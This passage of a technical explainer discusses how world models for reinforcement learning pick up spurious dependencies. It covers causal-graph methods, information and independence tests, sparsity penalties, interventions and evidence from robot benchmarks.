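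The saving shrinks if the environment has many regimes. Each of the k² possible arrows among k variables can be present or absent, so there are 2^(k²) possible patterns of influence, or about 10³⁰ for ten variables. Pitis and colleagues incorrectly put the number at k·2^k, which is 10,240 in that case. Real environments presumably have far fewer patterns than are possible, but the method depends on this.

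### The same gap can produce different errors

The two diagnoses are compatible. In the wiper example with perfect agreement, no recording shows the wipers on and the brake off. A causal model still predicts the correct change in speed for that combination, 0 m/s². The dense model with a small penalty predicts about −2, and one with weights of 6 and −10 would predict −10. All three models lack data on this combination, so training can't correct any error there, and the size of the error depends on how much weight the model gives the wipers.

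A successful remedy therefore doesn't identify a single cause. Recordings of drivers who wipe dust off the windscreen without braking would correct the dense model, but so would removing the wipers from its inputs. Similarly, Hansen and Wang attribute the ignored actions in their study to missing data, because the recordings contain too few different actions in similar states. But a model that ignores its action may also depend spuriously on the state, as in the red-light example.

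*OnlineWM* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to both the data and the training objective. In its example, a world model for games fails to follow the command "look up" during a walk, because the two rarely occur together in the training data. The usual objective doesn't correct this, since a model can produce realistic video by following common patterns of motion.

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such gaps by varying how often the behaviour policy departed from its default action. In one task, a simulated robot pushes a block towards a target. Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best action, scaled so that the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average.

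When 25% of the clips showed other actions, regret was close to zero. At 5%, it was 0.25. Giving rare actions more weight in training lowered it to 0.17, and also weighting towards the planner's own choices lowered it to 0.14. At 0.5%, all three versions had a regret of 0.72 or 0.73.

At 5%, changing the training loss led to better decisions from the same clips, so missing data were not the whole problem. At 0.5%, there was too little data to reweight. However, the level at which reweighting helps depends on the task. It did help at 0.5% in a simulation of a kicked ball and on video of a real robot, but it increased regret at the higher levels in a task where an arm pushes a block.

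Kim and colleagues then added 300 clips to the 0.5% dataset of the first task. Regret fell to 0.30 when they chose actions that were missing from the data, and to 0.31 when they chose actions uniformly. It was 0.38 both when the clips came from the same behaviour policy and when they were chosen where the model was most uncertain. A model can have low uncertainty where its predictions are wrong, so its uncertainty is an unreliable guide to what is missing from the data.

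### When more data do not help

If the behaviour policy never takes an action, more recordings of that policy can't fill the gap in the data. If it takes the action occasionally, more recordings help, but slowly. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* compared large expert datasets with small targeted ones on the task of pushing a T-shaped block. Its method collects episodes in which the agent's action can be inferred from the outcome.

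The researchers tested the models on the behaviour of a weak policy. Over 33 steps, a model trained on 3,000 expert episodes and 500 targeted ones put 48.5% of the agent's pixels in the right place, compared with 27.5% for a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes. The model trained on the larger dataset did better when a different policy pushed the block away from its goal. It placed 28% of the block's pixels correctly, compared with 20% for the model trained on the smaller dataset.

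The paper also proves that knowing the action can improve a model's predictions by at most the information that the action carries about the next state. That information is the same quantity as in the red-light example.

The theorem is less general than the paper's conclusion that narrow data limit any model trained on them. It compares the model's improvement with the information under the same mix of states and actions. A model that had learned the true effect of the brake would gain only 0.08 bits on the drivers' recordings, but a full bit when a planner brakes half the time. Narrow data therefore make the brake's effect hard to learn, but a model can still represent it.

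A hidden confounder is a different problem from missing actions. The door recordings include presses of both buttons, but more recordings like these would still mislead the agent. It needs either recordings that include the light or button presses that don't depend on it.

### When the right inputs do not help

A causal model can still fail when it applies a rule to inputs outside the range it learned the rule from. If the dials could also show the letter A, the hundred recordings would contain no evidence about what happens to an A next. The same applies to the car braking at an unrecorded speed and the gripper holding a cube by its edges for the first time.

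Good predictions in new combinations also don't guarantee a good policy. Pitis and colleagues give the example of pool balls that are far apart. Over one step, each ball moves independently, so a model can predict each one separately. Over a whole game the balls collide, and the best shot depends on where all of them are. A policy trained only on the recorded positions may fail in new ones, even if the world model predicts each step correctly. Pitis and colleagues instead train the policy on new combinations produced by the model.

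### What different tests can establish

Missing data and spurious dependence interact, so a single test rarely separates them. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) started robot world models from the same state with different actions and compared the predicted videos with a simulator's results. All six models trained on expert recordings did worse on other actions than on the expert's. Some predictions showed a broken or vanishing arm, while others showed a realistic movement that didn't match the action.

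Chen and colleagues then trained the same models on a wider range of actions. The error in the path of the robot's hand fell by 21% for CtrlWorld and by 47% for Motus. The wider range contained the same kinds of actions as the test, so this shows that the missing examples mattered, but not whether the models could now handle combinations still missing from the training data.

Shuffling actions has a different weakness. If an action changes little in the next frame, even a perfect model makes almost the same prediction with the wrong action. A low score is therefore evidence of a fault only where the action has a visible effect.

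The table lists what each test can establish about a world model:

| Test | Telling result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one input that cannot affect the outcome | The prediction changes | The model relies on that input | Whether the input predicted the outcome in training or was merely irrelevant |
| Shuffle the actions | The error barely rises | The model makes little use of the actions in those recordings | Whether the actions had much effect there |
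| Try several actions from the same state in a simulator | The predictions don't match | The model is wrong about the effects of those actions | Whether it misreads the scene, lacks data or uses the wrong inputs |
| Supply the true states instead of images | The errors remain | Misread images are not the only cause | Whether the rest comes from missing data or wrong inputs |
| Retrain on broader data | The errors shrink | The old data were not enough for that model | Whether a model with the right inputs would have needed the new data |

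## What happens when the spurious dependencies are removed?

Researchers can keep the same recordings and remove some of the model's inputs, rather than retrain it on broader data. If its predictions for unfamiliar states then improve, and nothing else about the model has changed, those inputs were causing errors. Researchers first have to identify which inputs to remove, using recordings in which the spurious ones may help to predict the outcome.

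### Predicting with and without an input

To decide whether the clock affects door A, Wang and colleagues predict the door's next angle twice, once from all the inputs and once from all of them except the clock. They then compare the predictions on held-out recordings. If leaving out the clock loses almost no information, they cut the link. The measure is the conditional mutual information,

average of log [ p(next sⱼ | all inputs) / p(next sⱼ | all inputs except sᵢ) ],

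and a link from sᵢ to sⱼ stays in the model only if this average reaches a threshold ε.

In the wiper recordings with 99% agreement and measurement noise of 1 m/s², leaving out the wipers loses nothing, because the brake already contains all the information they could add. The loss from leaving out the brake is about 0.05 (using natural logarithms), because the wipers don't match the brake in 1% of the records. With a threshold of 0.01, one of the values Wang and colleagues used in training, the method therefore keeps the brake and cuts the wipers.

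If the two inputs agree 99.9% of the time, leaving out the brake loses less than 0.008. The method then cuts both, and the model predicts the same deceleration whatever the driver does. A lower threshold would fix this, given enough data to measure such small losses. If the inputs always agree, no threshold works, because each makes the other redundant.

Testing every pair with its own network would take more than 500 networks for the simulated robot arm. Wang and colleagues instead use one network per predicted variable. The network turns each input into a list of numbers and keeps the largest number at each position across all the lists. Setting an input's numbers to minus infinity removes that input, because they can never be the largest. The same network can therefore predict from all the inputs, all but one, or only the causal ones.

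The test identifies the true links under five assumptions:

- Two variables are independent, given the others, exactly when the causal graph implies it. Perfect agreement between brake and wipers violates this.
- The state contains everything needed to predict the next state.
- Every variable affects its own next value.
- Variables don't affect each other within a single time step, and the state contains no redundant information, such as both the joint angles of an arm and the position of its hand.
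- Given the current state and action, the next values of the variables are independent of each other.

Together, the second and third assumptions rule out hidden confounders such as unrecorded rain. Suppose rain affected both the wipers now and the speed a moment later. If the wipers were off a moment ago and are on now, it has probably just started to rain. The wipers' previous setting would then help predict the speed even when the whole current state is known, which would violate the second assumption.

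The proof assumes that nothing causes the agent's actions. This is harmless when the agent chooses them from the recorded state, because the test already accounts for that state. It causes problems when the agent responds to something unrecorded, like the skipper who steered against a hidden current.

### How accurate are the graphs?

Wang and colleagues compared the links they found with the true ones in their simulators. The table also shows a rival method, which penalises the model for each input it uses:

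| Environment | Method | Links classified correctly | True links found | Reported links that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, collider | Information test | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| | Penalty | 99.4% | 89.1% | 99.3% |
| Chemical, chain | Information test | 100.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| | Penalty | 99.7% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Chemical, full | Information test | 99.1% | 91.7% | 96.8% |
| | Penalty | 97.7% | 79.4% | 91.7% |
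| Robot arm | Information test | 90.2% | 61.2% | 98.0% |
| | Penalty | 84.4% | 45.9% | 83.9% |

The first column of percentages makes both methods look better than they are, because most possible links don't exist. For the arm, the figures imply that about 135 of the 552 possible links are true. The information test found about 83 of these and added one or two false ones. A method that reported no links would have classified 76% of possible links correctly for the arm and about 92% for the full chemical graph.

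The method was therefore very good at removing false links from the arm's model but much worse at keeping true ones. Many of the missing links ran from the fixed block and the randomly moving block to the arm, which both blocks can obstruct. Such contacts are rare in the recordings, so ignoring the blocks adds little to the model's average error. The model may then miss collisions for the same reason that driving models fail to predict crashes, and a planner that uses it may send the arm into a block.

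Wang and colleagues also chose the final threshold for each run by comparing the resulting graph with the true one. They did this for both methods, so the comparison between the methods is fair, but an engineer who doesn't know the true graph can't choose a threshold this way.

One of the dense models that did badly when irrelevant objects moved had the same architecture and training recordings as the causal model, but used every input. This is good evidence that the links removed from the causal model caused the dense model's errors.

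### Independence tests

FOCUS, the method that Zhu and colleagues tested on the toy car, uses a statistical independence test to find the links before it trains any network. The test compares how similar pairs of records are in each variable, so it can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. It gives a p-value, the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the variables were independent. FOCUS keeps a link if the p-value is low.

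The result of the test depends on which other variables it holds fixed. To check whether the wipers affect the next speed, it has to hold the current brake pressure fixed, because the rain otherwise makes the wipers and the next speed correlated. But it must not hold fixed something that both affect, such as the noise in the car a moment later. Wipers and speed both add to the noise, so holding it fixed would create a new correlation, in which the car tends to be slower when the wipers are on.

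Zhu and colleagues therefore hold fixed all the other variables at the current time step and none at the next. FOCUS needs only this one set for each pair of variables because the future can't affect the past. A general method would have to search through possible sets, and the toy car's six state variables and one action give 2,048 of them for each pair.

FOCUS also has to choose a cut-off between low and high p-values. It sorts the p-values, divides each by its rank, and puts the cut-off where the result jumps most. Without the division, the largest gap would often lie among the high p-values, which are sparse, and FOCUS would keep too many links.

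FOCUS's accuracy on the toy car's links fell from 99% to 62% with a test that detects only linear relationships, and to 65% when the researchers also held the next step's variables fixed. The choice of test and of which variables to hold fixed therefore both matter, at least in this small environment.

The policy results are harder to attribute to the removed links. FOCUS copies the network for each state variable and blocks different inputs in each copy, so its model is larger than a single dense network of the same design. Some of its advantage over MOPO could come from the separate copies. Testing a version with the same copies and no blocked inputs would settle this, but Zhu and colleagues don't report such a test.

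### Why a penalty on inputs is not enough

With a sparsity penalty, the network learns which inputs to use, and each input it uses adds a fixed amount to the training loss. This favours inputs that help a little at every step over inputs that help a lot but rarely. Suppose a coincidental link to a marker lowers the training error by 0.02 at every step, while knowing a block's position lowers it by 1 in the 1% of steps in which the arm touches the block. The average benefit is 0.02 for the marker and 0.01 for the block. A penalty of 0.015 per input removes the block and keeps the marker, and no penalty can keep the block without also keeping the marker.

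A model that uses fewer inputs can still generalise poorly if it keeps the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues observed this in their simulation of the arm. The penalty method's graphs contained about 12 false links, compared with one or two for the information test, and missed more of the true ones. Its predictions were also poor when the markers moved to unfamiliar places.

The information test also averages over all the recordings, so it undervalues rare contacts. Its advantage is that it measures how much each input helps on held-out data, which removes coincidences that don't recur.

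The 2024 method from Wang and colleagues is designed to make the test more sensitive to contact. An ordinary network predicts the next position directly and tends to smooth over the sudden change when a gripper touches a block. The new network instead scores candidate positions and is trained to score the true one above random alternatives. Its prediction is the candidate with the highest score, which can change abruptly when the gripper makes contact.

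With the same recordings, removing the spurious dependencies raised graph accuracy from 87.5% to 90.5% in an environment with blocks, and from 82.6% to 85.5% in one with a tool. It improved the choice of variables for a task much more. The method keeps every variable that affects the reward, directly or through other variables. For stacking blocks, it correctly classified 95.7% of the variables as needed or not, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary network. A single false link can bring in an unnecessary variable and everything that affects it, so small errors in the graph can add many inputs.

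### Links that change with the situation

A fixed causal graph has to include every link that ever matters. Pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked, but a fixed graph keeps the link from the push to the door even when the door is locked. If there are ten blocks on a table, any block could touch any other at some point, so a fixed graph needs up to 90 links between them even when no two are touching.

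*Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Hwang and colleagues, gives each situation its own graph. The world model learns to sort states into a limited number of groups while learning the links for each group. This is meant to avoid "locally spurious correlations", which come from inputs that matter in some situations and mislead in others.

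*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on this design. Its network encodes each state as a point, finds the nearest of several learned reference points, and uses that reference point's graph. Performance dropped sharply when there were fewer reference points than distinct graphs. Extra reference points mattered less, because they mostly duplicated existing graphs or were rarely active.

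They tested the models in a chemical environment whose links switch between two graphs depending on the objects' state, and in a robot-arm task called Magnetic. In the chemical test, they corrupted the values of two or six objects:

| World model | Accuracy, two objects corrupted | Accuracy, six objects corrupted | Reward in Magnetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, single network | 31.1 ± 1.7% | 32.4 ± 1.8% | 2.10 ± 0.22 |
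| Dense, one network per variable | 26.5 ± 3.5% | 26.7 ± 8.3% | 0.88 ± 0.52 |
| Causal, fixed links (2022) | 35.6 ± 1.9% | 42.2 ± 1.4% | 1.10 ± 0.67 |
| Switching links (2024) | 57.8 ± 9.9% | 47.7 ± 6.7% | 2.77 ± 0.45 |
| Switching links and interventions (2025) | 63.2 ± 13.9% | 50.0 ± 8.6% | 3.19 ± 0.14 |

The models with switching links were clearly more accurate than the fixed causal model when two objects were corrupted. In Magnetic, the fixed causal model earned less reward than the dense single network, so removing links that never matter doesn't always help much. The difference between the 2024 and 2025 methods is small compared with the variation between runs.

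Even the best of these models was right only about half to two-thirds of the time. As with Neural Production Systems, choosing a graph from the current state is also risky, because an unfamiliar value can lead the model to choose the wrong one.

### Gathering data that break the correlation

If an agent can act, it can also create the situations that its recordings lack. When it moves to a place without a rooster, the sun still rises, so a model that learns from this experience has to find a better predictor of the sunrise than crowing.

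Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, reward an agent for finding such situations. The agent lives in a small grid world, where it eats food to stay healthy and collects keys to open chests. Keys don't improve its health, but in two of the three layouts the agent usually picks up a key before it reaches the food, and the signal for food is noisy. The model therefore learns that food improves health when the agent is holding a key.

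The method starts with recordings of random actions and fits a linear model with a penalty on its weights. It then trains the agent on a special reward, adds the agent's new experience to the data, refits the model and repeats. Volodin and colleagues compared three rewards:

- **Loss:** the agent earns more when the model's predictions are worse.
- **Edge:** the method picks a suspected link, such as from keys to health, and rewards the agent for having many keys and poor health at the same time.
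- **Node:** the agent earns more for bringing one variable to a chosen value while otherwise behaving much as before.

When the researchers placed the items at random, the model learned the right causes without any special reward. In the other two layouts, it rarely learned them from random actions or from the actions of an agent pursuing the ordinary reward. All three special rewards helped in the smaller of these layouts, and the loss reward worked best. The other two rewards worked quickly once they targeted the right link or variable, but they often targeted the wrong one.

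Volodin and colleagues use a simple example to explain why random actions fail. A noisy but genuine predictor is wrong with probability p. A spurious one is always right in an easily reached state and always wrong in a state that takes n correct moves to reach. If a share q of the data comes from the harder state, the spurious predictor is wrong with probability q, so a model that can use only one predictor will use the spurious one whenever q is less than p. An agent that chooses randomly between two moves reaches the harder state with a probability of roughly 1/2ⁿ. For n = 10, that is about one in 1,000, so the model will use the spurious predictor even if the genuine one is wrong only 1% of the time. An agent that heads straight for the harder state makes q equal to 1, so the spurious predictor is always wrong.

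They therefore define the right causal model G as the one with the smallest error under the worst possible policy π:

G* = argmin over G of [ max over π of error(G, π) ].

In the example, the worst-case error is p for the genuine predictor and 1 for the spurious one. If some model fits every policy's data perfectly, special rewards are unnecessary in principle, because random actions eventually produce every sequence of moves. The method is most useful when even the right model makes some errors.

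The grid-world experiment is closer to the wiper story than the tests with irrelevant markers are, because holding a key did predict better health in the original data. It shows that targeted data can remove a spurious dependence. However, the researchers measured success by whether the model had the right links, and didn't test whether the agent made better decisions. They also designed the model's input variables by hand.

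### Curiosity about the right things

Rewarding an agent for bad predictions can also lead it to events that are hard to predict. When Wang and colleagues tried such a reward with the robot arm, the agent kept moving the same block around because a moving block is harder to predict than a stationary one. It neglected the blocks whose effects it had yet to learn.

Their own reward compares the dense prediction with the causal one:

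reward = tanh( τ · Σ log [ p(next sⱼ | all inputs) / p(next sⱼ | parents of next sⱼ) ] ),

where τ is a scaling factor and the sum runs over the state variables. If an event is random, both predictions are equally bad and the reward is near zero. If the arm hits a block that the causal model ignores, the dense prediction is better and the agent earns a reward.

This reward is better suited to finding missing links than to exposing false ones, because a false link in the causal model is usually also in the dense model, so both predictions are wrong at the same time. The edge reward in the grid world is suited to exposing false links, because it rewards the agent for finding evidence against a link that the model already has.

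The gain from better exploration was small. Graph accuracy was 90.2% with the new reward, 88.9% with the reward for bad predictions and 89.1% when the agent picked its skills at random. One percentage point is five or six links. All three agents could already use skills such as reaching, grasping and pushing, which made useful contacts more likely even without a good reward.

Zhao and colleagues reward an agent for visiting states where the model's estimate of which variables are linked is uncertain. The agent then changes one variable and checks whether the others change. They also tested two reduced versions of the method, each missing one part of this procedure. In the chemical environment with two corrupted objects, accuracy was 63% with the full method and 58% and 48% with the reduced versions. In another version of the environment with four corrupted objects, one reduced version did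 slightly better than the full method, at 50.6% against 49.8%. The benefit of interventions therefore varied, and the differences were often within the variation between runs.

These methods need an environment where experiments are safe and affordable. Zhao and colleagues note that interventions have costs and that an agent can never reach some states. In offline learning, engineers can only use existing recordings or create altered ones, as Ding and colleagues did. Adding accident videos or sampling rare tasks more often can also weaken a correlation, but neither targets a particular false link.

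### Are robot dynamics sparse at all?

Removing links between variables from a world model can only help if some of those links don't exist in the environment. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, checked this in eight standard control tasks from MuJoCo Playground, a collection of simulated robots. The simulator can calculate how much a tiny change in one current variable changes each variable in the next state. If this derivative is zero in every state, the link doesn't exist.

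For each task, the researchers recorded a million steps by a trained agent and counted the derivatives that were always zero:

| Task | Possible links between state variables | Links absent in every recorded state |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 16 | 3 (19%) |
| Swimmer | 256 | 30 (12%) |
| Cheetah | 324 | 17 (5%) |
| Walker | 324 | 17 (5%) |
| Ball in cup | 64 | 0 |
| Cartpole | 16 | 0 |
| Finger, spinning an object | 36 | 0 |
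| Finger, turning an object | 36 | 0 |

Each of the 348 possible links from actions to state variables was present at least some of the time. In total, a perfect causal model with fixed links could remove at most 67 of 1,420 links, or 5%. In Wang and colleagues' environments, far more of the possible links were absent: about 76% in the simulation of the arm and about 92% in the full chemical graph. The success of causal models there is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on a typical robot benchmark.

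Earlier work had run into this limit. Because of it, Zhu and colleagues used only the pendulum from MuJoCo. Wang and colleagues tested their method in a grid world where heavy objects push lighter ones. Any object there can block any other, so the method correctly found a dense graph and had no advantage over a dense model.

Pandaram and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to predict the next state, and these had far fewer zero derivatives than the simulator. Penalising all the derivatives produced more zeros but worse predictions. When they used the true derivatives in training, the networks' derivatives moved closer to the simulator's, but the predictions barely improved.

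### What defenders of causal models can answer

The training experiment didn't test generalisation, because Pandaram and colleagues measured prediction errors on held-out data from the same agents. A spurious dependence does little harm on such data, just as the wiper model predicts well on further rainy days. Even with the true derivatives, the networks never came close to the simulator's number of zeros, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they did.

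The count of links also includes negligible effects, because any derivative of at least 10⁻¹² counted as a link. An effect of 10⁻⁹ makes no practical difference to a prediction, so the number of links worth keeping may be much smaller than the number that exist.

The choice of tasks also matters. Most of these benchmarks contain a single robot whose joints are all connected, and none has a clock on the wall or markers on the table. A robot in a kitchen would encounter many objects that don't affect each other. The researchers acknowledge that they studied a limited set of environments and recorded only trained agents.

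Their results also support models with switching links. When the finger isn't touching the object, many derivatives are zero, and become non-zero on contact. In the ball-and-cup task, the same happens when the string goes from loose to tight. These patterns usually last for several steps. A model that detects contact could therefore use few inputs most of the time, even though nearly every link matters at some point.

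None of these answers helps when a link is real but the model gives it the wrong weight. Suppose running wipers add drag that slows the car by 0.01 m/s². A method that finds the true causal graph then has to keep the wipers, but a model trained on rainy days could still give them a weight of −0.99. Cutting links only corrects weights that should be zero, so correcting the others requires more varied data.

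### From named variables to images

All these methods start from a list of variables such as positions, speeds and colours, which camera images don't provide. Treating each pixel as a variable violates the assumption that the variables' next values are independent given the current state, because many pixels change together when an object moves unpredictably. Pandaram and colleagues left images out of their study because the same image can come from different states and the derivatives they needed generally don't exist.

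Wang and colleagues suggest first learning a short code in which each number represents one variable. If the code mixes variables, cutting links can't remove a spurious dependence. Suppose a network encodes the brake b and the wipers w as two numbers, u = b + w and v = b − w. The change in speed is −4b, which equals −2u − 2v. Both u and v are genuine causes of this change, so a perfect test would keep both, and the model would still receive all the information about the wipers. It could also learn the wrong weights, such as using only −2u, which predicts −2 m/s² whenever the wipers run and nobody brakes.

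Object-based world models address part of this problem by giving each object in the scene its own representation. A model could then remove the link between a marker and the robot arm without identifying which pixels belong to the marker. But dividing a scene into objects doesn't remove any links by itself, since the graph neural network that failed when the markers moved was also organised by object.

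Some spurious dependencies are also between properties of a single object, and cutting links between objects may not remove these. In Ding and colleagues' lifting task, a cube's colour was misleadingly correlated with its position. If one code represents the whole cube, this correlation remains after the links are cut. To remove it, the model would need separate codes for each object's colour and position.

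Engineers who already know which input is misleading can block it without a causal graph, even in a model that works with images. Dreamer 4 does this with the current task. But this only works for dependencies that someone has anticipated.

### Right inputs, fewer inputs or better data

Removing a link takes away a possible source of error, but it also leaves fewer inputs to learn about, which can speed up learning even if none of the removed inputs was misleading. This second effect may largely explain the faster learning in Wang and colleagues' lifting and stacking tasks, because their reward predictor also had fewer inputs.

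Their 2024 experiments make the effect of removing inputs easier to see, because all the agents used the same learning algorithm and differed only in the variables given to the policy. In a long task that required an L-shaped tool, the agent given every variable had learned only to grasp the tool after 40,000 episodes. The agent given only the variables the method selected learned much faster. In an easier walking task, nearly all the agents reached the top score within 20,000 episodes, so removing inputs made little difference.

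The exception in the walking task was an agent whose selection method had removed some of the robot's joint angles and speeds. It did badly because it needed those inputs. Removing inputs therefore helps only if the necessary ones remain.

A stricter experiment would compare three models trained on the same recordings, with the same architecture and number of links. The first would keep the true links, the second a random selection, and the third the true links but with some irrelevant inputs replaced by misleading ones. If the random selection did as well as the true links, the benefit would come from using a smaller model. If the misleading inputs did more damage than the irrelevant ones they replaced, the difference would measure the harm from spurious dependence itself. Repeating the comparison with data from a better exploration policy would show how much of that harm more varied experience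 can prevent.
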